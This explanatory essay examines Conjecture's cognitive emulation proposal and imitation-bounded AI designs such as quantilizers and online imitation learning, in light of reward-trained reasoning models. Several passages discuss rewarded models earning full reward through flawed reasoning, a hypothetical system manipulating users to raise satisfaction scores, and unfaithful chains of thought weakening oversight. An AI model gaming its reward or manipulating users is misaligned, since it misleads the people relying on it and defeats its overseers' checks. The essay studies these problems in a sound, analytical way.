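# Cognitive emulation and imitation-bounded AI after reinforcement learning for reasoning

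## What is the difference between learning by imitation and learning by reward?

Cognitive emulation is a plan for building artificial intelligence from understood parts that reproduce human ways of thinking and stay within human-level ability. The AI company Conjecture proposed it in *Cognitive Emulation*, posted online in 2023. Imitation-bounded AI is a related idea that covers any design in which a system is expected to stay near human ability or behaviour, either because it learns by copying people or because something holds it close to what people do.

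Both ideas predate a change in how developers train the leading language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Until late 2024, those models learned mostly by imitating what people had written. Since then, developers have also rewarded them on a large scale for reaching right answers, however they reach them. Whether a safety plan that relies on models being humanlike still works depends on what each kind of training does to a model.

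The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) defines imitation learning as learning in which an agent acquires a policy (a rule for what to do next) by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents. The agent being imitated, called the demonstrator, can be a human or another model. In reinforcement learning, the system makes attempts, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely, so a demonstrator isn't required.

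### Copying the solution

One arithmetic problem can show the difference. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 math word problems that a bright middle school student should be able to solve, each with a solution written by a person in ordinary language. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies, 16 people share them equally, and the task is to find how many each person eats. The human solution has three steps: 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, 8 × 12 = 96 cookies, and 96 ÷ 16 = 6 cookies each.

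A language model is a neural network, a set of simple connected units whose connections have adjustable strengths, called weights. The first and largest stage of its training is pretraining. Developers run a very large body of mostly human-written text through the network, and at every point the network assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in the text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this objective as predicting the next token on a webpage and distinguishes it from the objective of doing what a user asks.

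Suppose Beth's problem appears on a webpage with its solution underneath. Pretraining makes "96" more likely after "8 × 12 =". If the page is a forum where somebody gives the answer as 8, pretraining makes that answer more likely too, because nothing in the procedure checks the arithmetic. This stage produces a base model. Given only Beth's question, a base model might continue with a solution or with the next question on the worksheet.

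Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. When the examples are human demonstrations, the method is almost the same as pretraining. Cobbe and colleagues kept the next-token objective and replaced the pretraining text with their 7,500 training problems and the human solutions. Ouyang and colleagues did the same for general instructions, with a team of 40 contractors and demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. For Beth's cookies, fine-tuning raises the probability of the solution the person wrote, token by token. Another good solution is that each batch of 24 gives 1.5 cookies to each of the 16 people, so four batches give 6. Because nobody wrote that solution down, fine-tuning doesn't directly raise its probability and may lower it slightly, since the probabilities of all possible continuations must sum to one.

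The lines before the answer matter a great deal. Researchers call them a chain of thought, which *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines as a series of intermediate steps in natural language that lead to the final output. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a model of 6 billion parameters (roughly, weights) to give only the final number, the share of test problems it solved fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. Wei and colleagues got the benefit of these steps without further training. They put eight worked examples before the question, and a large enough model copied the format and did much better.

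The reasoning steps themselves help the model reach the answer, at least on problems like these, beyond any benefit from extra computation or from recalling knowledge learned in pretraining. Wei and colleagues tested the first alternative by having models write a row of dots about as long as the needed equation, and the second by having them write the reasoning after the answer. Each variant did about as well as no chain of thought. Wei and colleagues leave open how fully a chain of thought accounts for the computation behind an answer.

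### Rewarding the answer

Outcome-based reinforcement learning uses only the final answer, 6, and not the human solution. The model writes many attempts at Beth's problem, a program compares the last number of each attempt with 6, and training makes the matching attempts more likely, whatever steps led there. These include the three-step solution, the one that goes batch by batch, and even an attempt that gets 6 by adding the 4 and the 2 from the question.

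That last attempt succeeds only because of a coincidence in Beth's numbers. Over thousands of problems, adding the first two figures would nearly always fail, so training would make the habit less likely again. A shortcut that works more often would last longer, and how many such shortcuts survive is an empirical question.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compares imitation and reward on GSM8K, using the same 70-billion-parameter base model for both. One version learned by imitating human solutions. The other started with only five worked examples in its prompt and wrote 96 solutions to each training problem. The researchers trained it on the solutions that reached the correct final answer, then repeated the cycle. At test time, each version answered by majority vote over 96 attempts. The imitation-trained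 model got 22.3% of the final answers wrong, close to the reward-trained model's 23.5%. Learning by reward required only a few tokens of human labelling per problem, while imitation required hundreds.

Human annotators checked the reasoning in solutions whose final answer was correct. They found at least one mistake in 11.4% of the imitator's solutions and in 19.8% of the rewarded model's. In one of these, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the question asks how many masks he uses every two days. The model correctly calculated 6 masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by 2, and got 12. The final answer is right, so the solution would earn full reward despite the mistake.

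These error rates are noisy. They range from 4.8% to 18.0% for the imitator and from 7.9% to 31.7% for the rewarded model, depending on whether both annotators had to agree on a mistake or one was enough. It is still plausible that the rewarded model has the higher rate. Uesato and colleagues expect a wider gap outside mathematics, because a wrong step in arithmetic usually spoils the answer, while in other fields bad conduct can raise the score. Their example is a system that raises its users' reported satisfaction by manipulating them.

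The experiment also shows that the two kinds of learning overlap somewhat. The rewarded model learned by imitating written solutions, using the ordinary next-token objective, but it had written those solutions itself, and they had been selected by checking the final number. The two kinds of learning therefore differ less in the formula for adjusting the weights than in who wrote the solutions and how they were selected. Developers can also reward good steps through process supervision, which judges each step of the reasoning, for instance by having people mark the first line where a solution goes wrong. This would catch the error about two days in a day.

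Reinforcement learning from human feedback is easy to confuse with outcome-based training because both are called reinforcement learning. After the demonstrations, Ouyang and colleagues had their contractors rank several outputs for the same prompt, trained a separate model to predict those rankings, and used its predictions as the reward. The reward is therefore a prediction of human approval. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, likewise distinguish earlier methods, which taught models to follow instructions and hold natural conversations, from newer ones, which give positive feedback for correctly solving problems.

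The newer methods became public on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI announced a model called o1. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company used large-scale reinforcement learning to train o1 to produce a long chain of thought before it answers. On the 2024 papers of AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, the company's earlier model. Models like o1 are called reasoning models because of their long step-by-step output. Bengio and colleagues add in a footnote that the name does not imply human-like cognition.

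OpenAI gave few details of its method. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that based the reward on whether the final answer was correct, "without imposing constraints on the reasoning process itself". A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) thought that DeepSeek's work might have influenced almost all of that year's research on reinforcement learning in language models. In October, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that all major general-purpose models now go through reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning. DeepSeek still used imitation, since it started from a base model already trained to imitate a great deal of human text. For the finished R1, it also added thousands of examples of conversational,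 human-style reasoning before the main reward training.

### Three premises and two kinds of limit

Arguments for human-like AI as a safety measure tend to rest on three premises: the system's ability stays near human level, it reasons in a human way, and a person can inspect that reasoning. Any one of these can fail while the others hold, but they are easy to mistake for a single claim, probably because a human colleague more or less satisfies all three.

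Volume alone can take a system's ability far beyond a person's. A programmer could write the three steps of the cookie problem as ordinary code that anyone can read. The code would follow the same steps as a schoolchild, but it would solve millions of such problems a second without error. Language models can also do better when they are allowed more attempts. OpenAI entered a version of o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. Under the contestants' limit of 50 submissions per problem, it scored 213 points, which placed it at the 49th percentile. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the same model scored 362.14, above the threshold for a gold medal.

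Chess offers an example of non-human reasoning. Conjecture wants systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". A simple program can instead play in a way no person does, by going through every legal continuation a few moves deep, counting the pieces at the end of each, and printing all of them. If the search is shallow enough, the program plays about as well as a casual player, and a patient reader can check every line.

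Inspection does not work for an uploaded brain, a hypothetical computer copy of one person's brain. The copy would have that person's abilities and way of thinking. Conjecture notes in a footnote that people who think such copies are safe do so because they trust the copying process, and that the copy itself remains a black box.

A chain of thought can make the inspection premise look safer than it is. Uesato and colleagues caution that the text a model writes need not represent its internal reasoning, most of which happens inside the network. OpenAI attached a similar condition to its plans for monitoring o1's chain of thought, which would work "assuming it is faithful and legible". A chain of thought is legible if a person can follow it, and faithful if it states what actually produced the answer. The face-mask solution is legible but probably not faithful, since "2 days in a day" is unlikely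 to be why the model multiplied by 2.

The premise about ability depends on something keeping the system near human level, which could be its design or its training data. If the builders understand every part and how the parts combine, they can work out what the system is unable to do, just as the programmer of a four-function calculator can explain why it will never write a letter. Alternatively, a system that learns only by copying people may end up doing only what people can do, even if nobody understands the network.

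Cognitive emulation relies mainly on limits built into the system's design. Conjecture hopes that a much deeper understanding of the system would let its builders confine its abilities to a human-like range, and its website describes building AI component by component and using language models sparingly. If that worked, all three premises would hold. But the builders would have to understand everything important in the system, because a single powerful component that nobody understands could undo the limits.

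Imitation learning limits a model through its training data, which takes far less work but achieves less. Even a perfect copy of human behaviour would not support the premise that the model can be inspected, because the inner workings of models remain poorly understood, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The limit also lasts only as long as the model is trained by copying. *DeepSeek-R1* states the strong form of the idea, that models which replicate human thought are "inherently capped by the human-provided exemplars". The paper treats this cap as a drawback and a reason to drop human demonstrations, though it assumes the cap rather than measuring it. Reward training doesn't require understanding the network either. A developer can take a model that has learned by copying, replace Beth's written solution with the number 6, and continue training without a human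 solution as the standard.

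## What did cognitive emulation propose, and how was it to be built?

Conjecture published its proposal for cognitive emulation (CoEm) on 25 February 2023, a year and a half before OpenAI announced o1. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour had founded the company to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want even when those systems are very capable. CoEm postpones that problem. Conjecture wanted to build systems whose abilities it could predict and limit, and then use them to speed up the research needed to build a safe and more powerful AI.

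The proposal excluded reward-trained models from the start. Weeks before GPT-4's release, Conjecture said it wanted no powerful black boxes, "not even multimodal RL GPT5", meaning a future OpenAI model that handles images as well as text and learns by reinforcement. Later reasoning models therefore belong to the kind of system the proposal was already meant to replace.

### Human-like parts and a record of the Magic

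Conjecture proposed to emulate thought processes rather than simulate neurons. Suppose a hospital wants software that sorts job applications the way its personnel officer does. The officer checks for a nursing licence, then for ward experience, then for gaps in the employment history. A CoEm would make the same checks. Conjecture would accept either a neural network or a database lookup for the licence check, as long as the result is what a human mind would logically arrive at and every step is recorded. If the network also lowered an applicant's chances because of her surname, and the program kept no record of this, Conjecture would say that the abstraction "leaks".

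"Magic" is Conjecture's word for computation that works without anybody knowing how. It covers most of modern machine learning and a good deal of human intuition. Conjecture accepted that useful systems would need some Magic, but wanted builders to use as little as possible and to keep track of where they used it and why. It compared this approach to the programming language Rust, which prevents a class of memory errors by default. Rust programmers must put any operation that the compiler can't check inside a block marked "unsafe", so reviewers know where to look for such errors.

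The comparison also shows how demanding the proposal is. An unsafe block in Rust is usually a few lines long, and its writer can state what must be true for those lines to be safe. Nobody can do this for a large neural network, so marking where a program uses one shows the reviewer where the risk is but gives them very little to check.

An uploaded brain would be almost entirely Magic, whereas people would need to be able to trust a CoEm based on what they can see in the finished system.

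Conjecture's test for a CoEm is to substitute the system for the people in any scheme, such as a company's procedure for approving payments. If the scheme breaks or its behaviour changes drastically, the system is not a CoEm. The reasoning is that laws, contracts and audits are all designed around roughly human limits, so they should keep working for a system that shares those limits. Conjecture claims that societies have long experience of how people behave and of how badly things can go when they behave poorly, not that people are especially good or stable.

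One part of the post is hard to reconcile with this test. Conjecture expected that a system with human-like thinking would be easy to direct to new tasks, as people are, and that builders could leave out most emotions, values and desires. Yet a footnote says that social rules depend on unstated constraints, including emotional, cultural and self-preserving ones. For example, a bank's yearly audit keeps a clerk honest partly because the clerk fears prison. If the bank replaces him with a system that has his bookkeeping skills but no fears, the audit can still find missing money, but it no longer deters theft. To pass the test, builders would need to know which human traits each institution relies on, and it isn't clear that anyone knows this.

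### The roadmap as engineering

The post gave almost no technical detail. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (July 2023) gave a little more. It describes libraries of small programs that each automate a piece of human work, supported by models trained for specific tasks, with a person overseeing the whole system. Conjecture also rejected using gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights, to produce all of a system's behavior, because nobody understands the goals that result.

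The engineering plan, *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024), followed on 2 December 2024, less than three months after o1. Leahy and Alfour treat AI as a software problem. They argue that people want AI to run "cognitive programs", instructions one could write down for an intern but can't yet turn into ordinary code. They think developers build such programs very badly, and illustrate this with an online account by a former Oracle employee. He said that changing one line of code in the company's database meant running millions of tests over several days. Developers of language models can't test each piece separately, as Oracle's engineers could. They can only test the whole network, and repairing one failure often causes another that nobody predicted.

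The roadmap has five phases. Phase 1 is Tactics, a web platform that the public could already try. A tactic is a small program that can hand part of its work to a language model. In the simplest example, one line of code asks a model for a random fluffy mammal and stores the answer in a variable that later lines can use. Tactics makes the program available to other software and handles the database, the logins and the extra computing power needed when many people use it at once. Users could switch between language model providers. Most of this is ordinary infrastructure with no special connection to safety. Leahy and Alfour put it first because their researchers had lost more time to poor tools than to a lack of ideas.

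Phase 2 is a programming language called CTAC, for Cognitive Tactics, that combines ordinary code with written prompts. It is modeled on Ltac, the language in which users of the proof-checking program Coq write strategies for finding proofs. Ltac has a keyword, "try", that runs a strategy and restores the whole proof to its previous state if the strategy fails. In most languages, the programmer would have to write code to save and restore that state.

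Leahy and Alfour wanted equally short commands for working with language models. One would apply a tactic to twenty websites and combine the results by meaning. Another would review the record of a run and, if something seemed wrong, halt the run until a person had checked it. They also suggested "reflect", which would have the system write notes on its own recent steps, and "reify", which would turn a record of steps into a new tactic. The halting command matters most for safety, though it would presumably need a language model to judge whether something had gone wrong, and that judgment would itself be Magic. Outsiders could use CTAC, but Leahy and Alfour called it an "early proof of concept", and "reflect" and "reify" were still only ideas.

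In Phase 3 the system takes on many more tasks without any single task becoming harder. The inspiration was Voyager, which other researchers built to have GPT-4 play the computer game Minecraft. GPT-4 acts in the game only by writing short programs called skills, and later skills can call earlier ones. What Voyager learns therefore accumulates as code that a person can read, rather than as changes to a network's weights.

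Leahy and Alfour concede that the same method would be quite unsafe by default on an ordinary computer with a keyboard and mouse, because nothing limits what such a system might learn to do. They propose controlling the code it writes. People could review each skill before it runs, watch and pause it while it runs, and study the record afterwards. Older measures of complexity, such as the number of separate paths through a program, could identify skills too complicated to review.

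Voyager shows how this can go wrong. Leahy and Alfour looked through the skills from one run and found sensible ones, such as "craftChest" and "mineCoalOre". They also found "catchFiveFishSafely", "mineCopperOreWithStonePickaxe" and "mineFiveCoalOresV2". A competent programmer would write one mining skill with the ore, quantity and tool as parameters. With three ores, five quantities and three tools, Voyager could write 45 separate programs where one would do. Each would be readable, but the safety of the approach depends on somebody reading them all and knowing how they interact. Leahy and Alfour call this the key problem of the phase. They had built some in-house debugging tools for it, but these were not ready for wider release.

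Phase 4 concerns harder tasks, many of which are poorly suited to code. A writing style is hard to put into rules, for instance, and some jobs have to run too quickly for a long series of written steps. The network itself has to learn these tasks. Leahy and Alfour wanted a procedure of "deliberate teaching", in which the developer adds one piece of knowledge, checks how the model has absorbed it and what else has changed, and reverses the step if necessary. Existing models are a poor starting point because nobody knows everything they learned in pretraining. They therefore imagined an "empty language model", trained first on patterns and not on facts. Developers would then add only the facts that the application needs, and would know both what the model had learned and what it had generalised from it.

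It's doubtful that patterns and facts can be separated so neatly. In the problem of Beth's cookies, multiplication is a pattern, and the fact that a dozen means twelve could be added later. But a model that can follow a conversation has to know that people resent being lied to, which could count as a fact about psychology or as a pattern in how people talk. Leahy and Alfour wanted to prevent a model from picking up human psychology by accident, for example from programmers' comments in code. An empty language model could avoid this only if the patterns it learned first contained no psychology.

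Nobody at Conjecture had built one. Leahy and Alfour wrote that a true empty language model was too expensive for them, so they worked on fine-tuning existing models and predicting how those models would generalise. They called this work highly speculative, but in the same paragraph they reported significant progress and said they thought they knew "how to get all the way". They published the roadmap without results that would let a reader judge these claims.

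Phase 5 is cognitive emulation proper, in which programs solve problems as people do. The clearest example is mathematics, where techniques for proving things spread mostly by word of mouth. A few are well documented, such as forcing, a method for showing that certain statements can't be settled from the usual axioms. A major milestone for CoEm would be to distil such intuitions systematically for programs to reuse at scale. Leahy and Alfour reported a fair amount of work on this phase, too, but they left the questions of what human cognition is and how to achieve it in software for "another day".

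### Objections and replies

Readers objected to the lack of detail from the beginning. Conjecture had explained that it would share little because other developers were racing to build AI as powerful and general as possible. One reader commented that the post was less a research agenda than a list of desirable properties, with no account of how to achieve them, and another called it a wish. In March 2023, *Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal* asked, among other things, how many researchers would work on the idea and why Conjecture expected a system made of many parts to be human-like. Someone replied that a follow-up post would appear within a couple of weeks, and a later commenter asked whether it was still coming.

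Secrecy makes some sense if the method would also help the developers whom Conjecture feared, but it left outsiders with nothing to test. The roadmap partly addressed that complaint 21 months after the original post, since people could now use Tactics and CTAC and see how Conjecture meant to organise a program. The roadmap didn't explain how a program comes to think like a person, the idea that the proposal is named after.

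Another worry was that a CoEm would take too long to build. Conjecture admitted in the original post that its path was slower, and in a footnote compared two chess systems. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, needed a lot of specialised human work. AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, was in some sense simpler and far stronger. The comparison is damaging to a plan to put human knowledge back into the design. One reader argued that a CoEm would be harder to build than any other general AI, because it resembled the approaches that researchers had tried without success before deep learning. If so, another system would become useful for safety research first, and dangerous systems would follow soon after, before the CoEm was ready.

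Another reader gave the sequencing of the human genome as an example of a late starter catching up. A competitor using a different technology started nearly seven years after work on the first sequence began, and the two projects finished at about the same time. But the competitor caught up because its technology was faster, and Conjecture expected its own to be slower.

Leahy addressed this point in late 2024, during an online discussion of the roadmap. He wrote that CoEm was a plan for staying below general AI, not for building it. He described it as a "grubby engineering compromise" that met the minimum conditions for doing science on such systems. This is a fair answer to the charge that CoEm would lose a race, because Leahy wasn't proposing to win one. But the plan then requires someone to stop the other developers, and Leahy accepted that it depended on governance.

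Running CoEms fast or in many copies creates a problem within the design. In April 2023, *A couple of questions about Conjecture's Cognitive Emulation* asked whether a system is still at human level if it writes in seconds a text that takes a person hours. Its example is political protest. Under an authoritarian government, a large protest has to grow from a small one, which gives the police time to suppress it. If CoEms could plan and coordinate much faster than people, the government might lose that advantage. That could be a good result, but it shows that institutions depend on human slowness in ways that nobody has listed. A reader of the original proposal added that many copies running at high speed could amount to a civilisation with thousands of years to plan.

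Such a system would fail Conjecture's own test, since the schemes it joined would behave very differently. The builders could slow it to human pace and allow only a few copies, but then it would contribute about as much as a few extra employees. Conjecture hoped that CoEms would be "vastly accelerating" research on alignment, and a system that does this has to differ from a human workforce in speed, numbers or cost. The plan's purpose therefore conflicts with its test. The builders could partly resolve this conflict by allowing fast work only on narrow tasks where speed changes little else, such as checking proofs. That would be useful, but it falls well short of replacing people in any scheme.

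Human thinking is also harder to explain than the slogan about chess suggests. One reader, a moderately good player, wrote that he looks only a few moves ahead and relies mostly on an intuition for good moves that he can't explain. AlphaZero seemed to him to play the same way. If he is right, a system that is good at chess for human reasons would contain a lot of Magic. Conjecture had already classed much of human intuition as Magic, so copying human thought conflicts with minimising Magic wherever people can't say what they are doing. The roadmap's answer is to distil intuitions into written techniques. This probably works best in subjects like mathematics, where practitioners have already written down some of their techniques.

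Another objection from a reader of the roadmap was that developers often give up legibility to gain ability, and might do so with a CoEm too. Leahy replied that a developer who did so would no longer be following the CoEm approach, though he admitted that this was true by definition and not very interesting. His reply leaves open whether a program that stays readable can do the difficult work Conjecture wanted from it. The same reader thought developers could easily make progress on readable but weak systems without learning anything about the capable ones that matter.

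The reader also asked how the plan would deal with familiar alignment problems, such as whether a system's goals stay the same as it changes. Leahy hoped to make these problems irrelevant. A developer who can't be sure that a system will behave can build something more predictable instead. This approach depends entirely on being able to predict what a system will do. Yet in the same exchange Leahy wrote that no theory tells a programmer in advance which tasks a given set of programming tools and neural networks can solve, and that he doubted one would arrive soon. Without such a theory, he proposed using as much ordinary code as possible and restricting the neural parts. That is sensible engineering, but it supports a weaker claim than Conjecture made in 2023, when it hoped that builders could limit a system's abilities to the human range by understanding it.

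### When the component is a reasoning model

The tools that Conjecture released relied on language models from other companies. Leahy and Alfour expected even the third phase to run on existing models, and they could not afford to pretrain the kind they wanted. So although a tactic's own code is readable, it depends on a language model that the tactic's author didn't build and can't interpret.

The shortest tactic passes a task to a model and returns the answer. Anyone can read this program, and on any task that fits into one call, it is as capable as the model. A longer program containing the same call can do at least as much, unless it restricts the model's input or output. Making a program readable therefore does not limit what it can do, so any limit has to come from those restrictions or from the model.

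This mattered less with older models, because they were bad at long tasks. Suppose a team in 2023 writes a program to fix software bugs. One call to the model summarises the bug report, the next lists the files that are probably involved, and another drafts a change. Ordinary code then runs the tests. The team has to divide the job this way because the model would usually fail if it tried to do it all at once. The plan is therefore written into the program, where a reviewer can read it and compare it with how an engineer would proceed.

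Now the team replaces the model with a reasoning model and changes nothing else. The call that drafts the change may work through twenty possible repairs, discard nineteen and return one, for reasons the program doesn't record. The team may also delete the calls that summarise the report and list the files, because it no longer needs them. That would make the program shorter and easier to read, but more of the reasoning would happen where the reviewer can't see it. Even if the supplier provides the chain of thought, the reviewer gets a long text that may not faithfully reflect the model's reasoning, instead of a plan that the program had to follow.

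This undermines the claimed limit. Conjecture wanted builders to predict what a system could do, but here the system's ability changes and a reviewer comparing the two versions would see only a different model name. Conjecture also wanted human-like reasoning, but while the program can fix the order of the calls, within each call the model uses whatever methods its training rewarded. Nothing in the program or the reward training keeps the component at human level. The system now contains the sort of model that the 2023 post excluded. This is hard to avoid for anyone who buys the best component available, because reward training is now standard for the major general-purpose models.

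Some limits do survive, such as a restriction on what a call can return. If a call may return only one of four labels, it conveys at most two bits, and a hundred calls convey at most 200 bits, about as much as 25 typed characters. A better model can choose the labels more accurately, but it can't use them to deliver a working program. Such a component could sort customer complaints quite safely, but it couldn't learn as Voyager does, because Voyager's model has to return code, which has no comparably tight limit. For code, the protection is the person who reviews each skill, and it weakens if the reviewer can't work out what the code is for. The team can also deny the program access to the network or to certain files.

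These are good precautions, which a security engineer would take with any untrusted component, however it reasoned. They restrict what the system is allowed to do but don't change the abilities its supplier gave it. In 2023, Conjecture had claimed that its architecture did more, by limiting a system's abilities and making it reason in ways people can understand.

Leahy's design might avoid this problem, because he didn't regard language models as essential. He saw them as stand-ins for "banks of patterns" that could take other and perhaps better forms. Small models trained for one task, as Conjecture described in July 2023, would fit the design, and so would empty language models if someone paid for them. Either could restore the original claim, provided the builders knew what each component could do. A developer with less money could keep an older model that learned mostly by copying people.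 Imitation would then limit the program to whatever extent it can, and the readable code around the model would add only restrictions on inputs, outputs and access.

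## Which other safety designs use human behaviour as a limit?

Cognitive emulation requires builders to understand a system's parts. Several older proposals let builders use a network that nobody understands, as long as they tie its behaviour to what people do or make it work in steps that people can read. These proposals differ in what they copy from people, and most don't try to keep the system at human level.

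### Choosing among the things people do

Suppose an investment firm uses a program to find the trading plan with the highest expected profit for the day. The program may choose a plan that also crashes the market, because it was instructed only to seek profit. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) uses a similar example to introduce the quantilizer, which the institute's Jessica Taylor proposed as a safer way to choose.

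A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, a list of possible actions with a probability for each. For the investment firm, this could be how likely a human trader is to choose each plan. The quantilizer ranks the plans by expected profit and keeps the top ones that together make up a fraction q of the total probability. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to the original probabilities. The builders copy both what people do and how often they do it, and the design limits how much harm the choice can cause compared with a person's choice.

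The bound takes only a few lines to derive. With q = 0.1, the surviving plans had a tenth of the total probability between them. Their new probabilities must sum to one, so the quantilizer multiplies each by ten, and every other plan drops to zero. If P(a) is the probability that a person chooses action a, and Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer does, then for every action

Q(a) ≤ P(a) / q.

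Let c(a) be the cost of the action, meaning any harm that the profit figure leaves out, and assume that no cost is below zero. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected cost under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under P.

Suppose human traders choose a plan that crashes the market one time in a million. In the worst case, every such plan is profitable enough to rank in the top tenth. A quantilizer choosing from that tenth then picks one with a probability of 0.000001 / 0.1, or one in 100,000. A program that maximised profit might pick one every time. The bound holds even if nobody knows which plans are dangerous or what the danger is. According to MIRI, quantilizers are optimal among strategies that limit expected harm in this way.

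A developer can get the same guarantee without a complete list of plans by drawing ten from a model of human traders and taking the most profitable. The chance that any of the ten would crash the market is at most ten in a million.

A quantilizer can outperform the average trader by selecting better plans, but the guarantee weakens as the selection gets stricter. To choose only from the best one in ten thousand of a person's plans, the firm would need q = 0.0001, and the limit on the chance of a crash would rise to 1%. At q = 0.000001 the limit is 100%, which guarantees nothing. A quantilizer therefore has no fixed ceiling at human ability. The developer chooses how far to go beyond typical human choices and accepts a proportionate increase in the possible harm.

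The assumption that harm is never negative also matters. Suppose half of the human plans do 100 units of harm to outsiders and the other half do 100 units of good. The average harm is zero, so ten times the average is also zero, but a quantilizer whose top tenth came entirely from the harmful half would do 100 units of harm every time.

The guarantee also covers only a single choice. If the firm runs the quantilizer every morning and a crash always results from one day's plan, the quantilizer's risk is still at most about ten times the human risk. Over 1,000 trading days, that is up to about 1%, compared with about 0.1% for human traders. The bound is much weaker when the harm takes several choices in a row. For example, a trader might be able to corner a market only by choosing an unusual plan on five consecutive days. If people choose such a plan one day in a hundred, their chance of doing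 so on all five days is one in ten billion. The quantilizer could choose such a plan one day in ten, so its chance could be one in 100,000, which is 100,000 times the human chance.

The firm could restore the original factor by quantilizing once a year over plans for the whole year, but it would then select only once instead of about 250 times. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and leaves open whether some variant could fix this.

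A program told to find a good enough plan might satisfy its instructions by building a profit-maximiser. MIRI argues that a quantilizer will avoid this if its base distribution gives such delegation a very low probability. This works only while such delegation is rare among people. If traders routinely leave decisions to optimising software, the bound allows the program to do the same.

Most of the practical difficulty is in getting the base distribution right. A model trained on people's choices will make errors, and it has the least data on rare events. If human traders' plans crash the market once in a million times but the model's plans would do so once in ten thousand, the limit at q = 0.1 is ten times the model's rate, or one in a thousand. A language model trained only to imitate text is a possible starting point. A reasoning model is a worse one because reward training has already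 changed how often it produces each output. Developers sometimes pursue the same aim more loosely by penalising a model during reward training for departing from a more human-like model.

### Asking the demonstrator

Earlier proofs about imitation learning assumed that the environment restarts, which erases the effects of mistakes. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) drops that assumption. Its imitator learns while acting and sometimes hands the decision back to the human demonstrator. If the demonstrator would have been very unlikely to cause an event, the design limits the chance that the imitator causes it.

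The imitator holds a large set of candidate models of the demonstrator and weights each by how well it has predicted her choices so far. It ignores candidates whose weight is too low, according to a threshold α. For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any remaining candidate assigns and takes the action with that probability. If the candidates assign different probabilities, these minimums add up to less than one, and the imitator asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

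For example, one candidate might give action A a probability of 0.7 and action B a probability of 0.3, while another gives each 0.5. The imitator then does A with probability 0.5, does B with probability 0.3, and asks the demonstrator with probability 0.2. If the second candidate is right, the demonstrator chooses A half the time when asked, so the total probability of A is 0.6, compared with 0.5 if she had been acting alone.

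That is an increase by a factor of 1.2, or one plus the probability of asking, which is the maximum at any step as long as the true model is among the remaining candidates. When the imitator acts alone, it uses the lowest estimate, which can't exceed the demonstrator's real probability, so any excess comes from the occasions when it asks. As the candidates' estimates converge, it asks less often and the factor approaches one. This is an advantage over the quantilizer with q = 0.1, which can multiply a probability by ten at every step, however long it runs.

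The main theorem extends this reasoning to whole histories. An event that would be sufficiently unlikely if the demonstrator always acted remains unlikely when the imitator takes her place, even though the imitator starts with no information about which candidate is right. Another theorem shows that the probability of asking tends to zero, though the imitator may never stop asking completely.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the design with a simulated travel agency. The demonstrator recommends restaurants to three fussy clients by answering four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. She decides by intuition and varies her answers from night to night. A client leaves the agency if he sees strong evidence that the recommendations no longer fit his tastes. The imitator starts with about half a million candidate models. Over 20 runs of 32,768 time steps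 each, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left. Clients want a recommendation at three-eighths of the time steps, so the imitator asked for help at about 4% of those steps.

The proven limits are far looser than these results. The theory limits the sum, over all time steps, of the cube of the probability of asking. For the travel agency, if every candidate starts with equal weight, that limit is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, even though the sum can't exceed 32,768 because each term is at most one. The limit on bad events is also loose. If a disaster becomes a thousand times rarer under human control, the quantilizer's limit also falls by a factor of a thousand, whereas the imitator's falls only with a power of the logarithm. In practice, the theorem gives a useful number only for events that the demonstrator would almost never cause. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence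 on α unfortunate and don't know whether a better proof exists.

The theorem also depends on several assumptions. The true demonstrator must be among the candidates, which Cohen and colleagues concede is often unrealistic, since any computational model of a person will be somewhat wrong. The builders must set α well below the true model's initial weight, which they can only estimate. The environment must respond to an action the same way no matter who chose it, so a client who dislikes dealing with software would break the guarantee.

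The demonstrator must also choose as she would if she made every decision herself. This is probably hard to ensure. A travel agent who makes only one recommendation in 25, for example, may get worse at judging what her clients want. The imitator would then learn from different recommendations than she would have made if she had handled every request.

Even if all this holds, the imitator is useful mainly because it saves the demonstrator's time. It is designed to match her and, unlike a quantilizer, does not select better plans, so it would not help a firm that wanted to outperform its best trader.

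### A person who consults copies of himself

In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, wanted to get past that limit while still copying only one person. He imagined a man called Hugh who has a machine that answers questions exactly as Hugh would if he had such a machine himself. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano called this HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH".

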